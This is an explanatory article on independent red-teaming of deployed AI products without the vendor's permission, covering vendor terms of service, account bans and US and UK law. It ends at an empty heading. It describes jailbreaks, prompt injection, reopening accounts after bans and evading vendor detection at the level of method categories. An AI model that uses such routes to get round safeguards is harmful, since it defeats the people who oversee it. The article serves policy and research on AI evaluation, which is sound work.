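# Red-teaming deployed AI models without the vendor's permission: what independent researchers can and cannot test

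## What is a red-team study done without the vendor's permission?

Red teaming is testing a system by deliberately trying to make it fail or cause harm. When the system is an AI product, such as a chatbot or an image generator, the red team looks for inputs that lead it to produce things it should refuse, such as hate speech, a stranger's private data or instructions for a weapon. AI companies do a lot of this work in-house or commission it. Academics, journalists and campaign groups do it too, often through an ordinary customer account and without asking the vendor, the company that develops the system or sells access to it. Testers who work this way have the same access as any other customer and no assurance that the vendor will tolerate the test.

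### From war games to chatbots

The term "red team" goes back to the Prussian army, which in 1812 adopted a tabletop war game with blue pieces for its own forces and red ones for the enemy. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces the practice from there to the RAND Corporation's Cold War simulations, where red stood for the Soviet Union, and then to the US National Security Agency, which in the 1980s began sending teams to attack classified computer systems and find weak points before an adversary did. By the 1990s organizations were hiring "tiger teams" to do much the same to their own networks. In all of these cases, the side being attacked had arranged the exercise.

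The security definition of a red team still requires authorization. The glossary of NIST, the US standards agency, defines a red team as a group "authorized and organized" to imitate an adversary. In practice, the authorization takes the form of rules of engagement, which the team and its host agree on before testing starts. According to *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (Sinha, Grimes and colleagues, 2025), these rules set the scope of the test, the kind of attacker the team will imitate and what it must not do. They can also set a timetable for disclosure and give the team legal protection.

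Authorization became optional as the term "red teaming" moved to AI. In October 2023, the White House's *Executive Order 14110* wrote AI red teaming into US policy. The law firm Covington (2023) summarized the order's definition as a structured effort to find flaws, "often" in a controlled environment and in collaboration with developers, so working with developers was not always required. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy noted that the definition also covered much more than security and did not strictly require an adversarial attack. *What Biden's plan to rely on ethical hacking for AI safety leaves out* (Axios, 2023) described an even looser usage, which included any program that lets users find out which prompts produce bad outputs. The US government has since rescinded the order, but the broad usage remains. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues,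 2024) applies the term to outsiders who test released systems with or without the company's explicit consent.

Sinha and colleagues drew on a review of 99 papers about AI red teaming and 69 about security red teaming. None of the AI papers reported a pre-engagement stage, when a security team would agree its rules with the host. But a paper can leave out an agreement that existed, and a researcher who runs a downloaded model on her own computer has no host to negotiate with, so this is weaker evidence of missing agreements than it looks.

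In a red-team study done without the vendor's permission, the tester has no agreement with the vendor. The tester alone decides how far to go and when to publish, and nobody has promised not to sue. One could object that such a test isn't red teaming at all. Majumdar and colleagues see red teaming as a collaborative exercise that should begin before anyone builds the product, and they think attacking the finished product misses most of the point. Sinha and colleagues want AI testers and vendors to adopt the mutual obligations of the security field. Both are reasonable ways to understand the term, but unauthorized tests are also called red teaming.

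### Independence and permission

Whether a tester is independent of the vendor and whether the vendor allowed the test are separate questions, though discussions of outside testing often conflate them. An independent tester has no job at the vendor, no contract with it and no funding from it. Testers of either kind, independent or not, can work with or without the vendor's permission, so there are four combinations.

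A tester can be independent and have no permission. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus and the artist Reid Southen tested the image generator Midjourney and found what they called a visual plagiarism problem. Longpre and colleagues report that repeated account suspensions followed, without warning or justification. (Southen is one of that paper's authors, so this is the tester's side of the story.)

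Evaluators can also be independent and have permission, as when a government's AI safety institute examines a model under an agreement with the company. Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* (2024) describes a workshop where Lama Ahmad, OpenAI's red-teaming lead, mentioned such partnerships. Victoria Westerhoff also spoke there about the internal AI red team she leads at Microsoft, which has permission but is not independent.

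The remaining case is a tester who has a tie to the vendor but no permission. Public examples are hard to find, so this one is hypothetical. A researcher accepts free credits from a vendor for a study of bias, then uses them to test whether the model will help with weapons. The credits are a funding tie, but the vendor never agreed to that test.

The two questions affect each other over time. A public institute that hopes to see the next model early has some reason to stay on good terms with the company that grants access. Still, a vendor can give permission without choosing each tester. Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) write in *FLARE-AI* that organizers at the DEF CON 32 hacker conference gave participants a written statement of the model's intended use and the scope of the test, took their reports through a dedicated platform, and left disputes to an independent panel.

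Evaluators classify evaluations by their independence from the vendor. The vendor does first-party evaluation in-house and contracts out second-party evaluation, while people independent of the vendor do third-party evaluation. Longpre, Zhu and colleagues treat these as points on a spectrum. The interview study *Organization Matters* (2025) quotes staff of outsourcing firms hired to attack systems that other companies had built, a clear second-party case.

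The terms for outside testing don't indicate whether the vendor gave permission, and companies use "third-party" broadly. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an association of AI developers, uses "third-party assessment" for work that confirms or supplements a developer's own evaluations. Ahmad's description of third-party evaluation at OpenAI includes the company's own Red Teaming Network, whose members OpenAI asks to look for new risks. A reader who sees "third-party tested" in a launch announcement therefore learns only that someone outside the company did some of the work, not whether the company chose the topic, paid for the test or could have stopped it.

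### The model and the product around it

An AI model is the trained network that turns an input into an output. Almost everyone uses a model as part of a deployed system, which adds filters, standing instructions, any memory of earlier conversations, and an interface. One model can be part of many products. Developers told Longpre, Zhu and colleagues that to fix a flaw in Claude, for example, they need to know the version and how the user reached it, since people use Claude through a website, through a programming interface (API) and inside other companies' software such as the code editor Cursor.

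An unapproved study nearly always tests a deployed system, which limits what its results can show. When a chatbot declines to answer, an outsider usually can't tell whether a filter blocked the question, the model refused, or the interface cut the answer off. A harmful answer is good evidence about the product that gave it but weaker evidence about other products built on the same model, which may have different filters. Similarly, finding no harmful answers in the vendor's own app doesn't show that the model is safe in other companies' products.

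### The steps of a study, and where the limits bite

Suppose a consumer group wants to know whether a popular chatbot will give a dangerous diet plan to a user who says she is thirteen. (The study and its numbers are invented.)

The group first has to choose a harm to test for, which is partly an ethical decision. Severity, meaning how much damage an output could do if someone used it, is modest for a diet plan and enormous for a pathogen. The group may set a severity cap, a limit fixed in advance on how harmful an output it will try to obtain. The law also restricts the choice, most clearly for child sexual abuse material, because merely possessing it can be a crime whatever the purpose. Researchers who spoke with Longpre and colleagues said that fear of the vendor gave them an incentive to pick milder problems than they otherwise would, for instance by testing text when images would be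 more revealing.

Testers then write the prompts, perhaps forty questions in the words a thirteen-year-old might use. A study of ordinary use needs no other prompts. Other studies look for jailbreaks, inputs that get a system to produce what its safeguards (its trained refusals, filters and account monitoring) should block. When the harmful material is too dangerous to request, testers can substitute a proxy task, a safer request that stands in for the real one, though this makes the test less realistic. It also helps to check what a search engine returns for the same question. Sinha and colleagues relay the criticism that some jailbreak researchers don't check whether the forbidden material was already available through a web search.

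Researchers who sign up for an account accept the vendor's terms of service. These usually incorporate a usage policy that lists forbidden uses and outputs, and the test may well be among them. The sign-up also gives the vendor more control than older technology companies had. Anyone can query a search engine without an account, and many social media posts are public, but only the user and the vendor can see a chatbot's answers. Researchers who download an open model and run it locally don't need an account with the vendor, though a license may still apply.

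Running the trials takes a long time because these systems can answer the same prompt differently each time, so researchers have to repeat each one. Forty prompts asked ten times each make 400 trials. Access is the main limit at this stage, since the vendor can change the product halfway through or close the account. When Midjourney closed accounts, the lost subscriptions came to hundreds of dollars, and bans on credit cards and email addresses made it harder to start again. Running the trials can also carry legal risk, because statutes against unauthorized computer access may cover some kinds of probing, and in some places knowingly generating certain content is an offense.

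Next, two people might grade each answer against a written rule, with a dietitian deciding whether a plan is dangerous. If 60 of the 400 answers fail, the attack success rate, the share of attempts that produce the forbidden behavior, is 15 percent. That rate applies only to these prompts on the days they were run. Researchers can't tell from it how often real thirteen-year-olds get such a plan, because only the vendor has records of what they ask. Grading answers to chemical or biological questions would require specialists, whom a small group may not have. Reading harmful output for hours can also distress the graders.

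Last, the group reports the flaw to the vendor or another body that can act on it, and publishes the study. There are few established customs for reporting AI flaws. Nicholas Carlini, a Google DeepMind researcher who began his career in authorized security testing, told the Stanford HAI workshop that his old field had set rules about whom to tell and when, whereas with AI flaws he more or less writes a paper and posts it online. Sending the vendor an output as evidence can also be illegal if the output is illegal to possess. For publication, Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada, in *What information should AI evaluators share?*, asks evaluators to disclose enough for others to judge a study's limits and, where feasible, to repeat it, but that much detail may also let readers repeat the harm.

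### Why test without asking

Researchers work without the vendor's permission mainly to keep control over the topic. A vendor that approves studies can favor questions it is comfortable with, or people it knows. Longpre and colleagues describe applicants to access programs who never heard back, and a strong impression that knowing someone at OpenAI helped. They drew these observations from informal conversations among themselves and their colleagues, and were arguing for a safe harbor, a promise or law that would protect good-faith researchers. They concede that their sample leaves out everyone the risks had already put off.

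*Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) provides firmer evidence that outsiders add something. It compared 186 reports that developers issued with their models against 248 later sources, 211 of them wholly third-party. The outsiders covered bias, harmful content and unequal performance across groups more broadly and rigorously than the developers, whose own reporting was sparse and, on bias, in decline. The comparison sorts sources by who did the reporting, so it supports independent evaluation more directly than evaluation without permission. It also leaves out cooperative evaluations by bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute, because these deal with subjects outside its scope, like biosecurity.

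An outsider who notices a problem can also start testing the same day, without waiting for the company to read an application. A vendor that doesn't know about the test can't prepare for it, so the researcher tests the system as users encounter it. Researchers told Longpre and colleagues that they preferred to test deployed systems because millions of people use them, which makes the risks immediate. But an ordinary customer account limits how deeply they can study a model. The same researchers wanted to see the model's internal signals, compare it with a version without safety training, and have it stay unchanged for the length of a study, and such an account rarely offers any of that.

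## What do vendors' terms forbid, and how are they enforced?

A vendor's terms of service usually incorporate its usage policy, so a tester who breaks the policy also breaches the contract. This is true of Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025), which cover the chatbot Claude, and of OpenAI's terms for ChatGPT. Both companies forbid most red teaming that they haven't approved, so a tester who proceeds without approval is relying on the company not to notice or not to object.

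### What five vendors ruled out in late 2025

Davidson, Burnat and colleagues (2026), in *Regulatory gray areas of LLM Terms*, compared the terms of Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, OpenAI and xAI, collected in November 2025. They started with a list of every clause in Anthropic's terms, which were the most extensive, and added any clauses found only in the other four sets. All five vendors forbade abusing the platform, which often included breaching guardrails and getting around a ban. They concluded that the terms would prohibit research on how easily guardrails give way, "red-teaming or not".

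The vendors differed more in the kinds of content they named. The table lists the categories that matter most to a red team, as Davidson and colleagues recorded them.

| Prohibited category | Anthropic | OpenAI | DeepSeek | Google | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inciting violence or hate | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Endangering children | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Self-harm, bullying, eating disorders | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | – |
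| Weapons development | Yes | Yes | – | – | – |
| Misinformation | Yes | Yes | – | Yes | – |
| Sexually explicit content | Yes | – | Yes | Yes | – |
| Abuse of the platform | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

A dash is weak evidence that a vendor permits an activity, because all five vendors also ban illegal activity, which would cover much weapons work. The comparison is also inconsistent on fraud. Davidson and colleagues recorded no fraud category for DeepSeek in their table but reported in the text that all five vendors had some language on fraud.

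These documents are hard to read even for researchers with a checklist. In *Terms of (Ab)Use*, Pandit, Blankvoort and colleagues (2026) had pairs of annotators use a list of 59 questions to review the terms of six services, including Gemini and DeepSeek. In 57 cases one annotator reported something the other had not, and in 29 the two gave different answers. Google's rules were especially scattered. Davidson and colleagues found separate terms for the Gemini API and for Google's APIs in general, plus a policy on prohibited uses of generative AI, and had trouble telling which applied to what.

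### Bypassing safeguards

OpenAI and Anthropic have both revised their policies since that comparison. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), effective November 20, 2026, forbid "circumventing our safeguards" and "unsolicited safety testing". Both bans were already in a copy of the policies printed on October 3, 2025.

OpenAI doesn't define "unsolicited safety testing". The phrase most naturally means tests of OpenAI's systems that OpenAI didn't ask for, although it could also cover a customer who uses ChatGPT to probe someone else's product. On the natural reading, a study can break the rule without any jailbreak. The consumer group in the earlier example bypasses no safeguards when it sends forty plainly worded questions as a supposed thirteen-year-old, but it would still break the rule because OpenAI didn't ask for the test.

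Anthropic's *Usage Policy* bars users from intentionally bypassing guardrails "without prior authorization", for example by jailbreaking or prompt injection (planting instructions in material that the model will read). The rule also applies to people who never signed up with Anthropic, because the policy covers the end users of other companies' products built on Claude. An outsider who tests a shop's customer-service bot may therefore be breaking Anthropic's rules even if the page doesn't mention Anthropic.

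The same revision banned "sustained and needless" cruelty toward Anthropic's models. According to Hindustan Times' *What did Anthropic say about abusing Claude AI?*, the company stressed that model testing is still permitted. That assurance concerns the cruelty rule, but the clause on jailbreaking still requires authorization.

### Asking for forbidden content

Some content rules cover prompts as well as responses. Anthropic's ban on facilitating eating disorders extends to "requesting methods for restriction, purging, or compensatory exercise", so a tester could break it even if Claude refuses the prompt. OpenAI forbids using its services to promote unhealthy dieting to minors. In the consumer group's study, the promotion would come from the chatbot, but OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026) make users responsible for both what they type and the output they receive.

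Pandit and colleagues, who were concerned with fairness to ordinary consumers in the European Union, found that this arrangement was widespread. Users had to make sure that outputs met the provider's norms or risk losing their accounts, even though the provider gave them no control over how the model worked. The result is odder for a red team, because the output that proves a flaw can also put the tester in breach of the terms.

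A tester could argue that asking a model for a dangerous diet to expose the problem doesn't promote such diets. That is a sensible reading of a rule about promotion, and Anthropic describes its policy as a way to prevent real-world harm. But that argument doesn't help with OpenAI's ban on unsolicited testing, which applies whether or not the testing causes harm.

Vendors also add to the list of forbidden content over time. Davidson and colleagues found no specific rule on non-consensual intimate content of adults at Anthropic, DeepSeek or xAI in November 2025. Anthropic's current policy has such a rule, which covers AI-generated images.

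### Automated querying

Individual ChatGPT customers may not "automatically or programmatically extract data or Output" or get around rate limits. A script that sends 400 prompts to the ChatGPT website and saves the answers seems clearly to break the first rule. A researcher can run the same trials through OpenAI's API, which is built for automated queries and has its own contract. However, OpenAI has also barred API and business customers from bypassing safety mitigations.

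The API and the ChatGPT app are different deployed systems, so testing the API may not show a red team what teenagers see in the app. To test the app without breaking the rule on automated extraction, the consumer group would have to type its 400 prompts by hand. Registering an account with a false age would also break the terms, because OpenAI requires accurate information at sign-up.

Anthropic's usage policy restricts automation only for creating accounts and for "spammy behavior", but other parts of the contract may restrict it further. The policy also prohibits creating several accounts to submit similar inputs that break the rules, which would apply to a team that split repeated jailbreak attempts among its members to avoid attention. Davidson and colleagues' overview has no category for automated queries, so it doesn't show how Google, xAI and DeepSeek treat them.

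### Exceptions for research

OpenAI permits "research" and "model evaluation and benchmarking", but only within the limits of a passage about training rival models. Testing how well a model does arithmetic is evidently allowed, but testing how often it gives dangerous diet advice is both model evaluation and, quite possibly, unsolicited safety testing. OpenAI doesn't explain which description takes precedence.

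OpenAI can also grant exceptions case by case to "specific partners", after considering who they are, what they propose and what safeguards they have. Each exception covers only the approved partner and use. The policy's example is national security work. OpenAI's separate safe harbor had seemed more permissive. Longpre and colleagues report that OpenAI extended it to academic research on model safety after reading a draft of their paper in 2024, but the usage policies contain no matching exception.

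Anthropic has verification programs for cybersecurity and the life sciences, where approved customers can get adjusted safeguards. These programs mainly help people use Claude for work that its filters might block. Anthropic's policy also expressly allows security testing on systems the user owns or is authorized to test. Claude belongs to Anthropic, so that permission doesn't cover red teaming Claude itself.

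Davidson and colleagues found so little room for independent work that they proposed a standard "Research Use" addendum to the terms, which would require ethical oversight. Their paper examines only documents, and vendors may tolerate much more than their terms permit. They concede that they would need to interview affected researchers to confirm the consequences.

### From detection to appeal

Enforcement begins with detection, much of it automated. OpenAI and Anthropic both monitor use of their products, but the signs of misuse are often ambiguous. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes a "gray zone" of requests, such as translating texts or modifying code, that could be innocent or abusive depending on context. Red-team prompts are even harder to classify by their wording, because a good test of a safeguard resembles the misuse the safeguard is meant to stop.

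Vendors may respond with something milder than a ban. Anthropic's products can block an output as it appears, and the company says a block doesn't by itself mean the user broke a rule. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety*, a guide for developers, says automated systems rerouted suspicious requests from the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex to the older GPT-5.2. OpenAI acknowledged that legitimate security work could trigger this. When it wrote the guide, only a test version of one client notified users of the switch, so a researcher using another client could have unknowingly graded answers from the wrong model.

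Either company may warn the user next, but neither promises to. Anthropic can "warn you or throttle, limit, suspend, or terminate your access" if it suspects that a user has broken the policy, and it sets no order for these steps. Users may also not understand why they were warned. In *My Pro 5x Account Received a False “Cyber Abuse” Warning Email*, an OpenAI customer complains of receiving a warning after writing only ordinary web-page code.

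OpenAI can suspend an account for breach of its terms, to comply with the law, or if someone's use "could cause risk or harm to OpenAI, our users, or anyone else". The last ground doesn't require a breach. OpenAI also reserves the right to enforce terms it has previously not enforced, so a researcher who has jailbroken ChatGPT for a year without trouble has not gained permission to continue.

A suspension can also affect the people around the tester. Anthropic forbids anyone it has banned from opening a new account or using an existing one, and it forbids others from giving that person access. A colleague who lends the tester a login to finish the study therefore breaks the rules too.

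The last step is an appeal through OpenAI's support team. OpenAI promises to "work to make things right" where it has made a mistake, which helps a customer whose innocent code set off a filter. The process suits red teams badly because OpenAI may have made no mistake in penalizing a tester who broke the policy for a good reason, and it doesn't list having a good reason as grounds for appeal.

When Longpre and colleagues reviewed seven companies in early 2024, they found evidence of an appeals process only at OpenAI, Inflection and Midjourney, and rated each process as partial. Only Google and Inflection gave users any justification for enforcement. Without a stated reason, a researcher has to guess which prompt caused the problem and what to argue on appeal.

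### Midjourney and the early suspensions

Longpre and colleagues also knew that OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had suspended accounts during public-interest research, Midjourney most often. They withheld most of the details to protect the researchers' anonymity, so nobody else can check what those researchers had done, how long they lost access or whether they got it back.

The exception is the artist Reid Southen, whom Midjourney suspended repeatedly without giving a reason. The company may have objected to his research on visual plagiarism, or it may have been enforcing a rule against the kind of images he was producing.

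It is also unclear whether Southen could appeal. Longpre and colleagues cite Marcus and Southen's work for the claim that researchers had no opportunity to appeal, but elsewhere they credit Midjourney with a partial appeals process. These could both be true if Midjourney didn't offer the process to Southen, but Longpre and colleagues don't explain the discrepancy.

Midjourney also changed its terms of service to warn anyone who knowingly infringes intellectual property and costs the company money: "we're going to come find You and collect that money from You." Longpre and colleagues regard the change as a way to deter copyright research. Midjourney could answer that the clause is about infringement, which a company is entitled to discourage, but a researcher who wants to show that an image generator copies film stills has to make it copy some.

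Some of these conditions still apply to downloaded models. Meta released Llama 2 for anyone to run locally, so suspending an account can't cut off access, but under its license users lose their rights to the model if its outputs become part of intellectual property litigation.

### Bans in 2026

The more recent cases involve people who were using AI as a tool rather than testing it. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI and Anthropic AI Tools Restrict Users Trying to Remove Surveillance Ads* reports that an X user known as log4j was reverse-engineering Samsung televisions with Codex, OpenAI's coding assistant. The user claimed that OpenAI then banned the account for breaking its rules on cyber abuse. Tarun Gogineni, an OpenAI engineer, replied on X that nobody should lose an account just for reverse-engineering a device. He called the blocks largely accidental and said OpenAI was fixing the problem.

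This is a fairly clear admission about false positives from someone in a position to know. It doesn't confirm log4j's story, since only OpenAI can see what else the account had done. It also doesn't help people who study OpenAI's models, because the terms of use forbid customers to reverse-engineer them.

In another complaint, posted on OpenAI's community forum as *Codex "Cyber Abuse" False Positive*, a developer writes that OpenAI deactivated a ChatGPT Pro account on June 21, 2026, after a team had scanned its own app and servers for weaknesses. OpenAI then rejected the appeal and called the decision final, according to the post. OpenAI's policy bans attacks on "another's system", so if the account is accurate, the team did nothing forbidden. In another thread on the forum, *OpenAI False Ban on June 7, Appeal Denied on June 9*, a user says a second appeal was denied instantly "without review".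 The speed suggests automation, but customers can't see whether anyone looked at their case.

Violating the terms of a Google AI service could lead to suspension of the user's entire Google account, including Gmail, Drive and Photos. TechRadar's *‘I'm not risking my Gmail account’* describes developers who lost access after experimenting with the model Gemini 4 Neon and with Google AI Studio. The complaints most often involved connecting a Gemini subscription to third-party tools instead of paying for API use.

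Google confirmed that it had banned some accounts by "mistake", and its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said one developer had the account back. Google also rewrote the terms for its coding app Antigravity so that users who violate them lose access only to Antigravity. The reported change applies to that product alone. Google is also expanding text-message verification to help people recover accounts. This may prove who they are, but it doesn't address one of the main complaints about Google's largely automated appeals, which is that users aren't told what they did wrong.

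### The vendors' case for closing accounts

The risk of biological weapons gives vendors a serious reason to act before they are sure of a user's intent. In September 2026, Anthropic published a report on misuse of its models, saying it had blocked multiple accounts whose work could support the development of such weapons, according to a CNN story carried by Scripps News. Over 30 days, Anthropic identified about 35 distinct research efforts with potentially concerning activity, and it described five cases in detail. One user wanted help with a grant application for experiments on how the chikungunya virus spreads and evades immunity. Another, outside the United States, was studying how bird flu adapts to mammals.

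Anthropic described the people in the five cases as "working scientists" and couldn't be certain whether they meant harm. They drew suspicion partly because they had evaded controls that block users in certain regions and had taken steps to hide the purpose of their research. Anthropic argued that the legitimate uses of biology give bad actors "plausible deniability". If a company accepted every claim of scientific purpose, it couldn't stop someone who lied, and with a pathogen, one such error could do enormous harm.

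That argument also applies to red teams. A tester who pretends to be thirteen, or a terrorist, has to hide the purpose of the work because a chatbot may behave differently if it detects a test. Covert testing and covert misuse can therefore look the same to the vendor. The tester could identify herself to the company in advance, but then the test would no longer be a surprise.

The argument is much weaker for low-severity tests. Anthropic's cases involved dangerous pathogens and toxins, so they don't show that a vendor needs to ban somebody over diet advice or copied film stills. Anthropic's policy also allows it to throttle or limit an account instead of banning it. Vendors also have a conflict of interest, because they judge whether a tester is acting in good faith and an unflattering result would embarrass them. For this reason, Longpre and colleagues proposed an independent review of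 suspensions, along with other protections.

### How often do good-faith testers lose their accounts?

None of these sources supports an estimate of how often vendors suspend people who test in good faith. That would require the number of good-faith testers, the number suspended and the reason for each suspension. Longpre and colleagues name four companies but give no counts. Anthropic's figure of 35 is a count of research efforts, which may not match the number of accounts it closed, and those scientists weren't testing Claude.

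The 2026 cases are individual stories, mostly told by the person who lost the account. The cases involving the television, the company app and the ordinary web code had nothing to do with model safety. At most, they show that automated enforcement catches people who did nothing forbidden. It is reasonable to infer that red teams run at least the same risk, because they ask for forbidden material on purpose.

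Customers who lose an account have good reason to post about it, while those whose tests go unnoticed have nothing to report, so forums probably exaggerate how common enforcement is. Researchers who want to keep working with a vendor may stay quiet, which would hide some cases. In 2024, Longpre and colleagues described OpenAI's enforcement as often lax, even though many researchers were hesitant to red-team its models. That was before the complaints about Codex, and it may no longer be true.

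Bans can affect research even if they are rare. Matt Brown, a consultant at Brown Fine Security, told IBTimes UK that cyber restrictions were pushing him to buy his own hardware and run other models on it. In 2024, Longpre and colleagues found that most independent red teaming focused on Meta's Llama models, which researchers could run without fear of losing an account, and on OpenAI's models, which were popular, capable and easy to reach through the API. Convenience explains part of that pattern, but nobody has measured how much fear of bans contributes to it.

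## What does the law add to the vendor's terms?

A vendor can close a tester's account without going to court. The law matters when the vendor wants money or a court order, or when a prosecutor considers charges. *A Researcher's Guide to Some Legal Risks of Security Research* (Park and Albert, 2024) distinguishes civil from criminal liability. In a civil case, a private party sues, and the court can order the defendant to pay or to stop. In a criminal case, the government prosecutes, and a conviction can mean prison. Breaching a contract normally leads only to a civil case, but violating US anti-hacking law can lead to either.

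Only part of this law has so far affected people who red-team AI. Vendors have enforced their contracts by closing accounts, the US Copyright Office has taken a position on several jailbreaking techniques, and the criminal law on child sexual abuse material already deters companies from running certain tests. The risks from anti-hacking statutes, fraud law and defamation are more speculative, because lawyers mostly infer them from disputes over other software and social media.

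### Breach of contract

A tester breaches a contract by agreeing to it and then doing something it forbids. Creating an account makes the agreement hard to deny. Park and Albert write that US courts generally won't enforce terms behind an inconspicuous link against someone who had no meaningful notice of them. They also point out that a person who never agreed to a contract can't breach it, even if she is using a device borrowed from a friend who did agree.

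Anthropic's usage policy may not bind everyone who uses Claude through another company's product. A researcher who tests a shop's chatbot without seeing or accepting that policy would have a good argument that she has no contract with Anthropic. The shop's own terms could still bind her.

Even a clear breach may not be worth a lawsuit. Unless the contract sets a figure, damages depend on the contract's value, which is small for an ordinary subscription, and suing a researcher can hurt a company's reputation. Park and Albert expect most companies to disable the account instead. Occasionally a company might sue at a loss to deter others or suppress an embarrassing story. A company with a bug bounty, a program that rewards outsiders for reporting flaws, can still sue unless it has promised not to.

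Courts enforce non-disclosure agreements more readily than click-through terms, so a tester who signed one while working on the vendor's own red team faces more legal risk. People who run downloaded models can lose the right to use the software if they break its license, and continuing to use it may then infringe copyright. Park and Albert think security researchers would often have a good defense under fair use, the US doctrine that permits some unlicensed copying.

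### Section 1201 and the 2024 ruling

Section 1201 of the US Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) prohibits bypassing digital locks that control access to copyrighted works, including software. Courts have applied it to CAPTCHAs, the puzzles websites use to block bots, and to software that blocked automated players in an online game. Most courts don't accept fair use as a defense, so a researcher who bypassed a lock for an otherwise lawful purpose could still be liable. Jailbreaking a chatbot looked as if it might count as bypassing a lock.

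AI researchers petitioned for an exemption from section 1201 in the rulemaking that ended in 2024. The Justice Department and some members of Congress wrote in support of legal protection for such research. The Librarian of Congress, who oversees the Copyright Office, refused the petition, but the reason helped the researchers. According to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *A Partial Win for AI Red Teaming from the Copyright Office*, the Office concluded that section 1201 didn't apply to three common techniques: using jailbreak prompts or prompt injection, opening a new account after a ban, and getting around rate limits.

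The Center advocates for researchers and had an interest in presenting the outcome as a win, but it describes the limits carefully. The Office said only that these techniques *alone* don't violate section 1201. A tester who also breaks encryption could still be liable. An exemption would have protected researchers more firmly than the Office's interpretation, which a court might not follow.

Security researchers already have a temporary exemption, but it is poorly suited to chatbot testing. Park and Albert explain that it covers good-faith security research on a lawfully acquired device, or on a computer whose owner or operator has authorized the work. A commercial chatbot runs on the vendor's servers, which the tester has neither acquired nor been authorized to test. The research must also be about security, and the Center warns that studies of discrimination, inaccuracy or synthetic intimate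 images may not qualify.

The Copyright Office reviews exemptions every three years, and its next decision is due in 2027. Park and Albert note that the office takes comments about a year before deciding, so researchers who want an AI exemption in the current round have to make their case around the end of 2026.

### The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) is the main US anti-hacking statute. Its broadest provision covers anyone who intentionally gets information from a computer "without authorization" or by exceeding authorized access. A tester violates it only if she gets into a computer, or a part of one, that she has no right to enter.

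Courts used to disagree about whether the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) covered people who had permission to use a system but used it for a forbidden purpose. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that a police officer had not violated the CFAA when he searched a database he was entitled to search, but for a reason his department prohibited. According to Park and Albert, the statute applies to unauthorized access but generally not to misuse of authorized access, which may still breach a contract.

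The decision helps most red teams. Suppose the consumer group from the earlier example asks a chatbot for diet advice through its own valid accounts. The group may break the vendor's terms, but it doesn't seem to have entered any computer without permission.

How the CFAA applies to jailbreaking is less certain. Longpre and colleagues warn that developers could use it to sue researchers for accessing models in ways the developers didn't intend, though they acknowledge the legal analysis is complicated. A vendor might argue that a safeguard closes off part of the system and that a jailbreak breaks into it. The tester could reply that she used her own login and typed into the text box the vendor provided. After *Van Buren*, the tester seems to have the better argument, at least if all she gets is text the model generated. Her position would be much worse if she got another customer's files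 or information from the vendor's internal systems, because her login gave her no right to either.

A researcher's legal position also weakens if the vendor tells her to stop. Some courts have found that a cease-and-desist letter, combined with a breach of the terms, can show that access was unauthorized. It is less clear whether a technical block has the same effect. Opening a new account after a ban may therefore be lawful under section 1201 but still create a risk under the CFAA.

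A test can also harm bystanders. The CFAA permits researchers to study attacks in artificial conditions but may impose liability if an attack affects live systems or people. A researcher who plants hidden instructions on her own test page, where only her AI agent will read them, faces less legal risk than one who plants them where strangers' agents might follow them.

Any party harmed by the access can sue if it can plausibly claim at least $5,000 in losses. Some courts have counted the cost of investigating an intrusion toward that amount. Since *Van Buren*, some lower courts have counted only technical harm, which would make it harder for a vendor to sue over bad publicity. Most states also have their own computer crime laws, which may differ from the federal one.

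In 2022, the Justice Department advised its prosecutors not to bring CFAA charges against people who had done only good-faith security research in a way designed to avoid harm. Park and Albert call the policy promising but note that it doesn't bind courts. The policy also doesn't prevent a vendor from suing.

It is unclear how much AI research the policy covers. The policy takes its definition of good faith from the section 1201 exemption, which requires researchers to use their findings mainly to promote the security or safety of the machines or their users. A study of dangerous diet advice might count as promoting user safety, but a study of political bias would be harder to fit under that definition. Ilona Cohen, chief legal and policy officer at the bug bounty company HackerOne, said in CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support 'good faith' AI research* that the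 policy "doesn't necessarily apply to all AI research". HackerOne had asked the department for guidance on AI and later wrote a voluntary framework for companies.

### Two accusations of improper access

OpenAI has described adversarial prompting as hacking. The New York Times sued the company for copyright infringement in December 2023 and offered examples of ChatGPT reproducing its articles. In February 2024, OpenAI asked the court to dismiss parts of the case and alleged that the newspaper had paid someone to hack OpenAI's products with deceptive prompts. The Times said it had simply used the products to look for evidence of copying.

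OpenAI made the hacking allegation to discredit the newspaper's evidence. It wasn't suing the Times under the CFAA, the federal anti-hacking law, so the court didn't have to decide whether the prompts violated it. In April 2025, the judge allowed the main copyright claims to go ahead. The episode shows how a vendor may describe a tester whose results embarrass it.

The social media company X did bring a CFAA claim against a critic, the Center for Countering Digital Hate, though not over AI. The campaign group had published reports about hate speech on the platform. X accused it of scraping posts in breach of the terms of service and of using another organization's login to reach data held by an analytics company. A federal court in California dismissed the suit in March 2024. Park and Albert cite the ruling among those that limited CFAA losses to technical harm.

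X appealed, so that ruling may not be final. People can't breach a contract they never signed, but they can be sued for interfering with someone else's, which is a separate civil wrong. X made that claim against the group. A red team that borrows a colleague's account could face the same claim.

### The Computer Misuse Act

The UK's Computer Misuse Act of 1990 makes it a crime to cause a computer to perform any function in order to access a program or data, if the person knows that the access is unauthorized. A tester who asked ordinary questions through a valid account could argue that the vendor had authorized her access. That would be harder to argue if she was trying to extract the model's hidden instructions, or if the vendor had just banned her.

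The US Supreme Court's ruling in *Van Buren* doesn't bind British courts, so a tester in the UK can't assume that a valid login makes the testing legal. The government committed in late 2025 to revise the Computer Misuse Act, according to *Above the Parapets*, a post by disclose.io, which campaigns to protect security researchers. That commitment doesn't itself give a tester a defense.

### False identities

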